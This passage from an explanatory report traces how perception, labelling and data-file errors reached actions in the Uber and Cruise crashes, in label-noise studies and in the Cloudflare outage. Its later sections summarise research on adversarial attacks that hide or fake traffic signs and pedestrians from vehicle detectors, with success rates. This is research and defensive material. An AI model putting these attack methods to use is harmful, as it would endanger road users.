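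The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. The crash therefore had causes beyond the classifier's errors. Uber expected its classifier to make mistakes but removed or weakened several safeguards that could have limited the damage.

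When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even if braking would only soften a collision. It had also moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera triggered a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

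Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The software also contained other changes, so the test does not show which fix mattered most. The original concern about false alarms also remains partly unresolved. Uber reported no increase in them, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h, far slower than the car was travelling in Tempe.

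### San Francisco: from a tracked pedestrian to an unknown object

The evidence on the Cruise crash is less independent. Cruise (2024) commissioned a root-cause analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and published it with many passages blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated-vehicle safety, combined the report's scattered timelines into one sequence and disputed some of its judgements.

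On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking, briefly carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

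Up to that collision, the Cruise car had detected, classified and tracked the woman accurately. It had sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was in its lane, because its learned prediction model correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. Koopman objects that accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk leaves less time to react to surprises and appears to conflict with California's traffic law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other action to protect the pedestrian.

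The first gap in the pipeline appeared almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman. The car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked whether either path would cross the car's own and found no conflict. It did not account for the effects of a collision between the other two, so it did not prepare for a person landing in the car's lane.

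Tracking then became unreliable. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the software was recognising the woman only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car braked anyway, because it had also detected that the space ahead was occupied. This detection, like the lidar points that go directly to Autoware's planner, did not depend on a correct class. But braking started only 0.25 seconds before contact and reduced the car's speed from 31 to 30 km/h.

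Sources disagree on whether the car could have avoided her. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact, and Exponent calculated that the car would have had to send a braking command by then. Koopman correctly concludes that stopping in time was physically possible, but the calculation leaves no time for the software to detect her and decide to brake. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, which gave the car a more realistic opportunity to respond. Exponent doubts that reacting to that collision would have prevented the second one, which is hard to reconcile with its own 0.78-second figure. Exponent also concludes that a human driver probably could not have stopped either, which is easier to accept because people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

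### The pull-over

The Cruise car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, with her underneath. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later.

Cruise had designed its cars to respond to a collision according to how serious it appeared. The car would either stay where it was or pull over to get itself and any passengers out of traffic. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and partly on which side of the car was involved.

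Exponent ruled out the earlier lapses in classification as a cause of the pull-over. For that decision, Cruise's software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person, so an unidentified object counted as a pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's software gave less weight to an object it could not identify.

The collision software had no such protection against a wrong position. It used the most recent tracking data to work out where an impact had occurred. Just before contact, the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors involved, which could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her first. A side impact called for a less severe response than a frontal one, and the software directed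 the car to pull over.

Even then, the car might have stayed where it was, because the manoeuvre was meant to stop it in the outermost lane and it was already there. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that it had not reached an acceptable stopping place and drove on. Exponent calls the false side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

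The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 12 km/h. A camera on its left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body interfered with the wheels, and a mismatch in their speeds eventually triggered a protective stop.

That stop resulted from another wrong diagnosis. The car had registered a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the law firm that investigated Cruise's conduct, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024). The sensor was working, but one wheel was on the woman's leg and turning at a different speed from the others. Without this false fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. The episode also shows the limits of fault monitoring, which stopped the car because it mistook the difference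 in wheel speed for a broken sensor.

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved after the impact without human approval. Remote staff had a video and audio connection within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. A pause of even ten seconds might have let them see what had happened. Waiting can also cause problems, because robotaxis that stopped in traffic had already caused congestion and obstructed emergency services in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged the quick pull-over, though the published documents do not establish this.

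A similar error then passed through the company. Remote staff recorded the crash as a "minor collision", and the incident team in San Francisco adopted that rating, then raised it to the highest level about two hours after the crash. By then, a contractor at the scene had photographed blood on the road that showed how far the car had moved. The first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3.45 the next morning. In meetings with regulators later that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

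Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of its driverless software and places the defect in the collision detection subsystem. The company identified the risk as arising in collisions with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. It developed an update and said the car would have remained stationary with it.

Cruise also estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. If the estimate is right and such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between about 5 and 39 per cent. On those odds, the crash was somewhat unlucky, but a larger fleet would eventually have had the same problem.

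### Comparing the two crashes

In Tempe, the system assigned the wrong class at the first detection, and its tracking and prediction rules prevented it from correcting the error. New sensor data arrived for more than five seconds, but each time the class changed, the system discarded the earlier data needed to interpret it. In San Francisco, perception worked well until a violent event that the planner had not predicted. The dragging was caused by a position error that arose only at the moment of impact.

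The Tempe error could have been stopped at more points than the San Francisco one. A tracker that kept the pedestrian's past positions could have revealed her movement, and a predictor that allowed for jaywalking could have used it. Even without those changes, Volvo's braking system or an attentive operator could have intervened. In San Francisco, the best opportunity to stop the error was the decision to move after the collision. A car can usually wait after hitting what is presumed to be a person, and staying still would have been safe whether the impact was at the front or the side. A correct map might also have kept the car in place, but only by accident, since the software still would not have located the woman.

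The San Francisco crash is closer to what Perrow called a system accident. A misplaced pedestrian and a mislabelled lane edge are unrelated errors, and testing either alone might have missed the combination. The Tempe crash also involved several weaknesses, but most were known design choices. Uber knew that its emergency braking was limited and chose to rely on the operator to make up for it.

Both companies had also introduced the harmful behaviour as a precaution. Uber's action suppression was meant to prevent needless violent braking, and Cruise's pull-over was meant to prevent a second collision in traffic. Each precaution worked only if an earlier judgement was sound. Uber assumed that sudden emergencies were false alarms often enough to justify a one-second delay, and Cruise assumed that its software would correctly identify where the car had hit someone.

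The evidence for these comparisons varies in quality. The NTSB is independent, but it relied on Uber for the driving data and on Uber and Volvo for the simulations, and an employee of each company sat on the group that examined the vehicle's automation. Exponent worked for Cruise and could not guarantee that the material it received was complete. Koopman recommends assuming that the published account puts the company in the most favourable light, but his analysis depends on the same documents. Claims about what would have happened with different software are weaker still, because nobody outside the companies has published a rerun of the crashes with one stage changed at a time.

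Two crashes also cannot show how often errors of this kind lead to harm. Investigators examined them because they ended badly, and a run in which the tracker recovered or the pedestrian walked clear would have left no accident report. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Its software may have lost the history of many misclassified pedestrians on those trips without consequence, or such errors may have been rare. Estimating the chance that a misclassification leads to a collision requires knowing how often these errors occurred in total, and crash reports cover only the ones that ended in a collision.

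## How do wrong training labels and bad data files reach a running system?

Most of the errors in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes arose on the road, but the Cruise car's map had a mislabelled lane edge before the trip began. Such errors can enter a system slowly, when people or models mislabel training examples and a new model learns from them over weeks or months. They can also enter quickly, when a running model reads a data file that another program has just produced. A fault in that file can reach every copy of the model within minutes.

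### From a label to a habit

Suppose an annotation company labels street images for a carmaker, and its instructions do not cover people wheeling bicycles. Some annotators label them "pedestrian" and others "bicycle". Training fits the model to the labels, so the model learns whichever label is more common for such images. If most annotators choose "bicycle", training cannot reveal the mistake, because the labels are its only standard of correctness. On the road, the model may then classify people wheeling bicycles as bicycles, and later stages track them and predict their paths on that basis.

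For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts on perception systems for driving. One recalled uncertainty about whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. Another said different people might label the same vehicle a car, a truck or a van. A quality expert at an annotation company said teams repeat their mistakes when they get no feedback during the work.

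A label also passes through many steps before it affects a vehicle. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides model development into eleven steps and lists what can go wrong at each. Training is the sixth step and deployment the ninth. If data collection takes too long, for example, a model may learn from images of the wrong season. If a camera and a lidar record at slightly different times, their data will not line up. When a vehicle misclassifies something on the road, the cause may be work that another company did months earlier.

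### Why random mistakes average out

The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random errors as those that vary unpredictably from item to item, and systematic errors as those that push labels in a consistent direction.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 images of pedestrians, 1,000 of whom are wheeling a bicycle. The table compares two ways annotators might mislabel them. In the first, they pick a wrong class at random for 30 per cent of the images. In the second, they mislabel only the people wheeling bicycles, as "bicycle", 60 per cent of the time.

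| Errors | What the image shows | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Person without a bicycle | 6,300 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Random | Person wheeling a bicycle | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Systematic | Person without a bicycle | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Systematic | Person wheeling a bicycle | 400 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

The random errors produce 3,000 wrong labels, while the systematic errors produce only 600. A model can still learn the right answer from the random set because "pedestrian" is the most common label for both kinds of image. A model trained on the systematic set learns to classify people with bicycles as bicycles.

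Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give the general rule. Let t be the true probability that an image belongs to a class, and m the probability that it carries that class's label. If there are c classes and a share ε of the labels changes at random to one of the others, then

m = t·(1 − cε/(c − 1)) + ε/(c − 1)

With four classes and ε = 0.3, this becomes m = 0.6t + 0.1. The right class gets 0.7 and each wrong class gets 0.1, as in the table. Random noise brings the classes' probabilities closer together but does not change their order until ε reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 75 per cent for four classes and 90 per cent for ten. If all the mislabelled examples in one class get the same wrong label, the limit can be as low as 50 per cent.

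These limits apply only if every image in a class is equally likely to get a wrong label. Oyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network on artificial data in which some examples were more likely than others to be mislabelled. In the most harmful pattern, most of the wrong labels were on examples that clearly belonged to their class, and accuracy dropped significantly with only 10 to 20 per cent of labels wrong. They chose this pattern as the worst case, but real annotators probably make more mistakes on ambiguous images.

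Label errors can also cause trouble when they follow a more natural pattern, such as mistakes on unclear images. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images with effects such as blur, fog and low contrast, then had a group of classifiers label them. In low contrast, for instance, a dog loses the details of its fur and snout and starts to look like a black cat. Two established methods for learning from noisy labels failed on some of the resulting data in ways that they did not fail on data with a similar share of errors from unreliable raters.

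Averaging also requires enough examples. Suppose there are two possible labels and annotators choose the wrong one at random 30 per cent of the time. The chance that most of the labels are wrong is about 2 per cent with 25 images of a situation, but 16 per cent with five. Random mistakes can therefore still do damage in rare situations, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

### Tests that contain the same mistake

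Developers test a model on labelled images that they did not use to train it. The test labels often come from the same annotators and instructions as the training labels, so they can contain the same systematic mistakes. In the example above, the faulty model would match the labels of all 9,000 people without bicycles and 600 of the 1,000 with them, for a score of 96 per cent. A model that classified every pedestrian correctly would score only 94 per cent, so a developer who chose by test score would pick the faulty one.

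*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reported an early measurement of such mistakes. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, and people then checked them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. Removing or correcting these labels did not change how the models ranked. But a carmaker needs to know how often a model misses pedestrians, not just whether a rival misses more, and wrong test labels can distort that rate.

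Later work on object detection found that missing labels are a bigger problem than wrong ones. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four well-known image collections, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes for research on self-driving cars, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. At most 2.6 per cent of the original labels in any of the four collections had the wrong class. A missing label trains the detector to treat the object as background, so on the road it may miss similar objects without signalling an error.

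The new labels also changed the test results. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects without making false detections. YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 against those labels but 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first among the six detectors. The detectors trained on KITTI had apparently learned which objects its annotators tended to leave out. Rankings on the other three collections changed little.

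Much of this drop may reflect a change in labelling rules, though. KITTI's original annotators marked some regions as "don't care" and did not label the objects there, whereas the new labels cover everything visible. If we count only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class was at least 80 per cent certain from the annotators' answers, the missing labels fall from 57.4 to 2.4 per cent of the original total. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study of pedestrians in KITTI, also found that the number of label errors depended on how strictly the researchers defined an error, ranging from 4 to 76 per cent of the 896 original pedestrian labels. Even so, 228 pedestrians in the corrected data did not overlap with any original label.

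Software can find some label errors, but it misses many. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested, also one of the simplest, looks for detections with no matching label and ranks them by the detector's confidence. On the KITTI dataset, it found 62 per cent of the label errors, and 43 per cent of its warnings were false.

### Labels made by other models

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one model, the teacher, label the training data for another, the student. The teacher's mistakes then become the student's training targets, and many of them are systematic. *Pseudo2Real* (2025) describes this in speech recognition. If the teacher consistently mistranscribes rare words or a particular accent, the student learns to make the same errors. Developers can discard low-confidence labels, but this does not correct the mistakes the teacher makes with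 high confidence.

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) measured how much of a teacher model's error passes to its student. The task was to find and classify names in text, such as those of people, places and diseases. The researchers had large language models (the teachers) label the training texts, trained much smaller models (the students) on those labels, and tested both against clean labels. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. Missed names and false ones both lower the score.

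| Collection of texts | Small model, clean labels | Small model, language model's labels | Gain from clean labels | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 16.5 | 66.2 |
| CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 14.2 | 74.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 10.4 | 83.5 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 9.4 | 73.4 |

The small model scored about as well as the language model that labeled its training data, but it scored much better when trained on clean labels.

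Merdjanovska and colleagues also compared the two models' mistakes on the test texts. When the student missed a name, the teacher had made an error at the same place 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 81 per cent for names with partly wrong boundaries, 63 per cent for invented names and 55 per cent for names with the wrong type. Some of this overlap would probably occur without copying, because a passage that is difficult for one model may be difficult for another. The higher scores with clean labels are therefore stronger evidence that the labels caused the errors.

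A further test supports this. When the researchers removed every wrong label from another small model's training, the model did almost as well on NoiseBench as it did with clean labels. Finding the wrong labels required a clean copy for comparison, which developers who rely on a teacher usually do not have. A practical version that guesses which labels to ignore raised scores by only 0.8 to 2 points on average, depending on the collection.

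The training method affects how strongly a student model copies its teacher's mistakes. In ordinary training, the student learns the wrong words in the teacher's transcript as strongly as the right ones. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) describes an alternative for speech recognition. The student produces several transcripts of its own, and training favours those that are closer to the teacher's than the rest of the group. If none of them contains the teacher's wrong word, they all lose the same amount, so the error doesn't affect the comparison. The error's influence is proportional to the chance that the student makes the same mistake. This helps if the two models tend to make different mistakes, but it still reinforces the ones they share.

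Developers also use models to check labels. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, over half of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. One engineer's team trains a model on its annotations and runs it over all the data. Where the model's output differs strongly from the labels, the team has the sequences annotated again. This can find isolated mistakes on a scale that human review could not match. It is much less useful for finding systematic mistakes, because a model that has learned a mistake will reproduce it, and its output will match the wrong labels.

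### How common are data problems in practice?

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of how data problems spread. Researchers at Google interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health care, farming and wildlife conservation. Of these, 23 were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana or Uganda. The study introduced the term "data cascade" for a series of harmful later effects that starts with a data problem. Of the interviewees, 92 per cent had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3 per cent two or more.

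The most common trigger, which affected 54.7 per cent, was using models in physical conditions that were messier than the training data. Wind and rain moved traffic cameras, and models then failed to detect violations. A drop of oil on a medical image could make a healthy sample look cancerous. These problems took up to two or three years to appear, nearly always after the system was in use.

Another 43.4 per cent had problems because developers knew too little about the field. One team built a model to predict where poachers would attack, and learned only after deployment that its data omitted most attacks. Conflicting incentives, such as those between developers and the people who collected their data, affected 32.1 per cent, and poor documentation between organisations affected 20.8 per cent.

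The 92 per cent is a share of interviewees, not of projects or models. Sambasivan and colleagues found participants through professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, so the group may not be typical. They relied on what people remembered and chose to report, because the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone at work. They also defined cascades broadly, to include wasted effort and abandoned projects as well as wrong predictions. The regional comparisons rest on very few people. A lack of field knowledge affected eight people in the African group (57.1 per cent) and four in the American one (25 per cent).

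Later interviews describe the causes in more detail but do not establish how common the problem is. Saeeda and colleagues identified 18 recurring types of annotation error in the car industry's supply chain, including wrong classes, inaccurate boxes and poor handovers between companies. They left out problems that came up three times or fewer, and they did not measure error rates. People interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues said that a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct before anyone notices it. This happens partly because separate teams are responsible for the data sources, the models and the checks, and nobody is responsible for the whole chain.

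### The Cloudflare outage

A bad data file can cause a failure much faster than a bad label because it affects a model already in use. On 18 November 2025, such a file disrupted many websites that depend on Cloudflare, a company whose network carries and filters traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019.

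One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program). Customers can set rules that block traffic based on this score. The model depends on a "feature file", which lists the traits of a request that it should consider. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its entire network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

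At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began changing the permissions on this database. The query listed the columns of a table without specifying which database the table was in. Until then, it had returned only the columns in the main database, because the details of the underlying storage tables were hidden from the account that ran it. The change made those details visible, so the query returned many columns twice, which added duplicate rows to the feature file.

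The error came from an old assumption about what the query would return. The change worked as intended, and the model had learned nothing wrong.

The software that ran the model reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features, which seemed ample when it used only about 60. The new file had more than 200. Cloudflare's account doesn't fully explain the increase, since doubling 60 features would give only 120.

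The effect depended on which version of the company's proxy, the software that handles web requests, a customer was using. The newer version had no way to handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, a silent error much like the false file size in the Facebook case. Customers who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away real people, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

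At 13:05, engineers moved two services that other products relied on, one for storage and one for login, to an older version of the proxy because the same fault had milder effects there.

At first, the network repeatedly failed and recovered, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually across a cluster of database machines, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine with the change. The whole network could therefore switch between working and failing every five minutes, until all the machines had the change and every file was bad. A gradual introduction usually limits the damage from a faulty change, but here it only made the fault intermittent because each file went to the entire network.

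This pattern led engineers to suspect another in a recent series of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which ran outside the company's own network, then went down by coincidence, making it seem that an attacker was targeting both.

The bad file also slowed responses, because debugging tools used so much processing power to record the crashes. Engineers stopped the production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier, correct one. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the customer control panel for most of the next hour, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

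Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users, add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network, prevent error reports from using up computing resources, and review how every module in its main proxy behaves when something goes wrong. A strict check would easily catch a file with too many rows, but a file of normal length with wrong values that look plausible would be harder to catch and would reach the whole network just as quickly.

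## Which errors reach the action, and how is the faulty stage found?

Most errors in a driving pipeline have no visible effect, unlike the oversized file in the Cloudflare outage, which disrupted a whole network within minutes. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reran 100 simulated drives in which nothing had gone wrong, adding random noise to one stage's output. The drives used Pylot, an open-source modular driving system, and the CARLA simulator. The table shows the share of drives that then failed, averaged over three repeats. "Perception" covers everything up to the list of detected objects.

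| Stage | Small noise | Medium noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% (boxes off by up to 10%) | 4% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (paths off by up to 0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (paths off by up to 0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

(The 4 per cent is the mean of the three repeats, which gave 3, 1 and 9 per cent. The paper prints 6.)

Pan and colleagues' injection experiment counted the resulting errors in locating objects, whereas this one measured how injected errors affected the outcome of the drive. However, it tested only mild kinds of error. The noise moved or resized the boxes around objects but never removed an object or changed its class, and later stages can smooth out random shifts more easily than a steady error. The table therefore shows that a pipeline can tolerate a fair amount of inaccuracy, but it doesn't give a failure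 rate for missed pedestrians.

### What an error needs to reach the brakes

Research on deliberate attacks gives a better idea of which errors matter, because attackers try to cause errors that affect what the system does. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in computer security), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 121 papers on attacks that deceive the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. For each type of attack, they drew a graph of how the resulting error travels through the vehicle's software.

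The nodes of the graph are attacks, errors in particular components, and physical results such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for one node to lead to the next. An arrow can start from several nodes, as when a system combines camera and lidar data. Each error node has attributes, including the error's size, how close to the vehicle it appears, and how continuous it is from frame to frame. For example, an error that an attack produces in fewer than 90 per cent of frames gets at most "medium" continuity.

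Trackers filter out detection errors that don't persist across consecutive frames. Under the settings of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, a tracker starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. A false object that appears in only one frame is therefore never tracked.

Once a false object has a track, though, it can flicker and still seem continuously present to later stages. If it appears at random in half of the frames, the chance that it is absent from all six frames in any given set is 1 in 64, so the tracker usually fills the gaps. Zhang and colleagues' rules reflect this by letting tracking raise an error's continuity from medium to high.

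Prediction can cause a car to brake hard for a false object that still appears to be some distance away. A false object has to appear close to the car to trigger hard braking directly, which is difficult to achieve because lidar records nearby objects in great detail. A false vehicle further away is easier to create. If it seems to be moving towards the car's lane, the predictor extends its path until it conflicts with the car's own, and the planner may brake hard in response.

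The error must also survive sensor fusion. An object that disappears from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera, and the combined estimate may keep it. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system with fusion. Many published success rates therefore come from pipelines with less protection than a typical self-driving car has. Some attacks can still defeat fusion by deceiving two sensors at once or corrupting the one that most influences the combined estimate.

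Finally, the error has to change the plan. A false obstacle in the car's path does so almost anywhere, but a misread sign or a wrong prediction matters only in certain traffic situations. Whether an error changes the plan can also depend on the software. Apollo uses its learned predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and it may skip prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that makes a research model predict that a parked car will suddenly move might therefore have no effect on Apollo.

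Errors in the car's estimate of its own position spread more widely, because detection, prediction and planning all rely on it. In one demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues shifted this estimate by less than a metre, and the predictor then wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

Another of their demonstrations resembles the Tempe crash. They switched a nearby car's class to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker began a new track for the supposed motorcycle and discarded the old one, along with the car's history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car had no predicted path, even though its position had been correct throughout. The demonstration stopped at prediction, so it does not show that a vehicle would have crashed.

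The graphs are qualitative. Two experts drew each one separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen specialists then checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. The review leaves out end-to-end driving systems, so its conditions may not apply to a model without separate stages for tracking and prediction.

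### Fooling a detector and fooling a car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether hiding a stop sign from a car's detector makes the car run the sign. They printed stop signs altered using three published attacks and filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance, then dropped detections at those rates in a simulator. A complete tracker, planner and controller drove the simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), ten times at each speed.

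The detectors missed the altered signs between 5 and 71 per cent of the time on average across all distances, depending on the attack and the detector. But wherever the car stopped reliably for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for every altered one.

The YOLOv3 detector missed one altered sign in 62 per cent of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 10 per cent at 15 to 20 metres. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. The tracker therefore registered the sign while the car could still stop in time, so the earlier misses did not affect braking.

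The averages also included misses that the attacks had not caused. The 71 per cent figure was for YOLOv2, the weakest of the detectors, which could not recognise even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same measure, it missed the ordinary sign 66 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the signs to work best at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop. With a newer detector, YOLOv5, the average miss rate rose from 41 to 62 per cent. At 35 mph, the car went from stopping in all ten runs to crossing the stop line in all ten. This moderate rise in the average miss rate reversed the outcome because the added misses fell where the car had to decide whether to stop.

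The distance at which detection is critical depends on the rest of the car, including its braking and tracking. With the original signs at 35 mph, the car always stopped if it could brake at 6 m/s². With braking limited to 3.4 m/s², it crossed the line in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent with settings from an older version of Autoware, which make the tracker drop an object sooner. Gentler braking has to start further from the sign, where detection is less reliable.

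Errors were much more likely to reach the action when the object was a pedestrian. When the pedestrian wore clothing with a pattern from an earlier attack, an average of 47 per cent of simulated runs ended in a collision. With YOLOv3, the rate rose from zero at 25 mph to 80 per cent at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the attack may not have caused all of these collisions.

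Much the same team later tried to hide signs from four car models on the market, made by some of the best-selling brands in the United States (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks.

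They attribute much of the difference to memory. Once these cars recognise a sign, they remember its type and location until they have passed it, however long that takes. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed every time the car could recognise it, but faking a sign takes only one success.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to read a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of hiding it all ten times. If the car detects a fake sign as real only 10 per cent of the time, it still has a 65 per cent chance of doing so at least once and storing the sign in its memory.

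A later test on commercial cars fits this pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the cars' displays showed fake speed-limit and children-crossing signs in 97 per cent of runs. The test had only ten runs per scenario, and it did not measure whether the cars changed speed.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to safety

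The usual scores for object detectors average over all objects, so they give many harmless errors as much weight as dangerous ones. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

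They propose measuring an error by the effort it would demand of the car. If the other object moves at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

a = v² / (2·(R − v·t))

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in on the object, R is the distance between them and t is the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, an object 50 metres ahead requires braking of 1.1 m/s². At 10 metres, the figure is 7.1 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

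Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the highest braking demand while it goes undetected. They score a false object by multiplying the average braking demand by how long the object persists. In one recorded scene, a false object that would have required braking of 1.5 m/s² scored almost twice as high as another that would have required 6.4 m/s², because it lasted eight times as long.

Duration can also change which detector looks better. In one set of recorded drives, the detection and tracking system CenterPoint produced about 40,200 false cars, compared with 36,200 for AB3DMOT. But AB3DMOT's false cars would have caused about 50 per cent more unnecessary braking in total.

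Across two sets of recorded drives, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors may be higher, because their collision check ignores lanes. In one set, about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. The method also does not include a planner, so they recommend it for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying that a car is safe.

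Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, compared several detection scores with collision rates in a simulator. Two standard scores had correlations of 0.70 and 0.81 with the collision rate. A third score, which also penalises a detector for placing an object too far away or leaving part of it uncovered as seen from the car, reached 0.93. The squared correlations show that the weakest score accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates and the strongest for 86 per cent, so standard accuracy is informative but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

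When training a driving model to detect objects, they also gave more weight to the side of each object nearest the car. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell by 30 per cent, from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, even though detection became slightly worse by the standard score, which fell from 52.4 to 51.5. These figures are averages over ten training runs and come from recorded drives, in which other road users could not react to the car.

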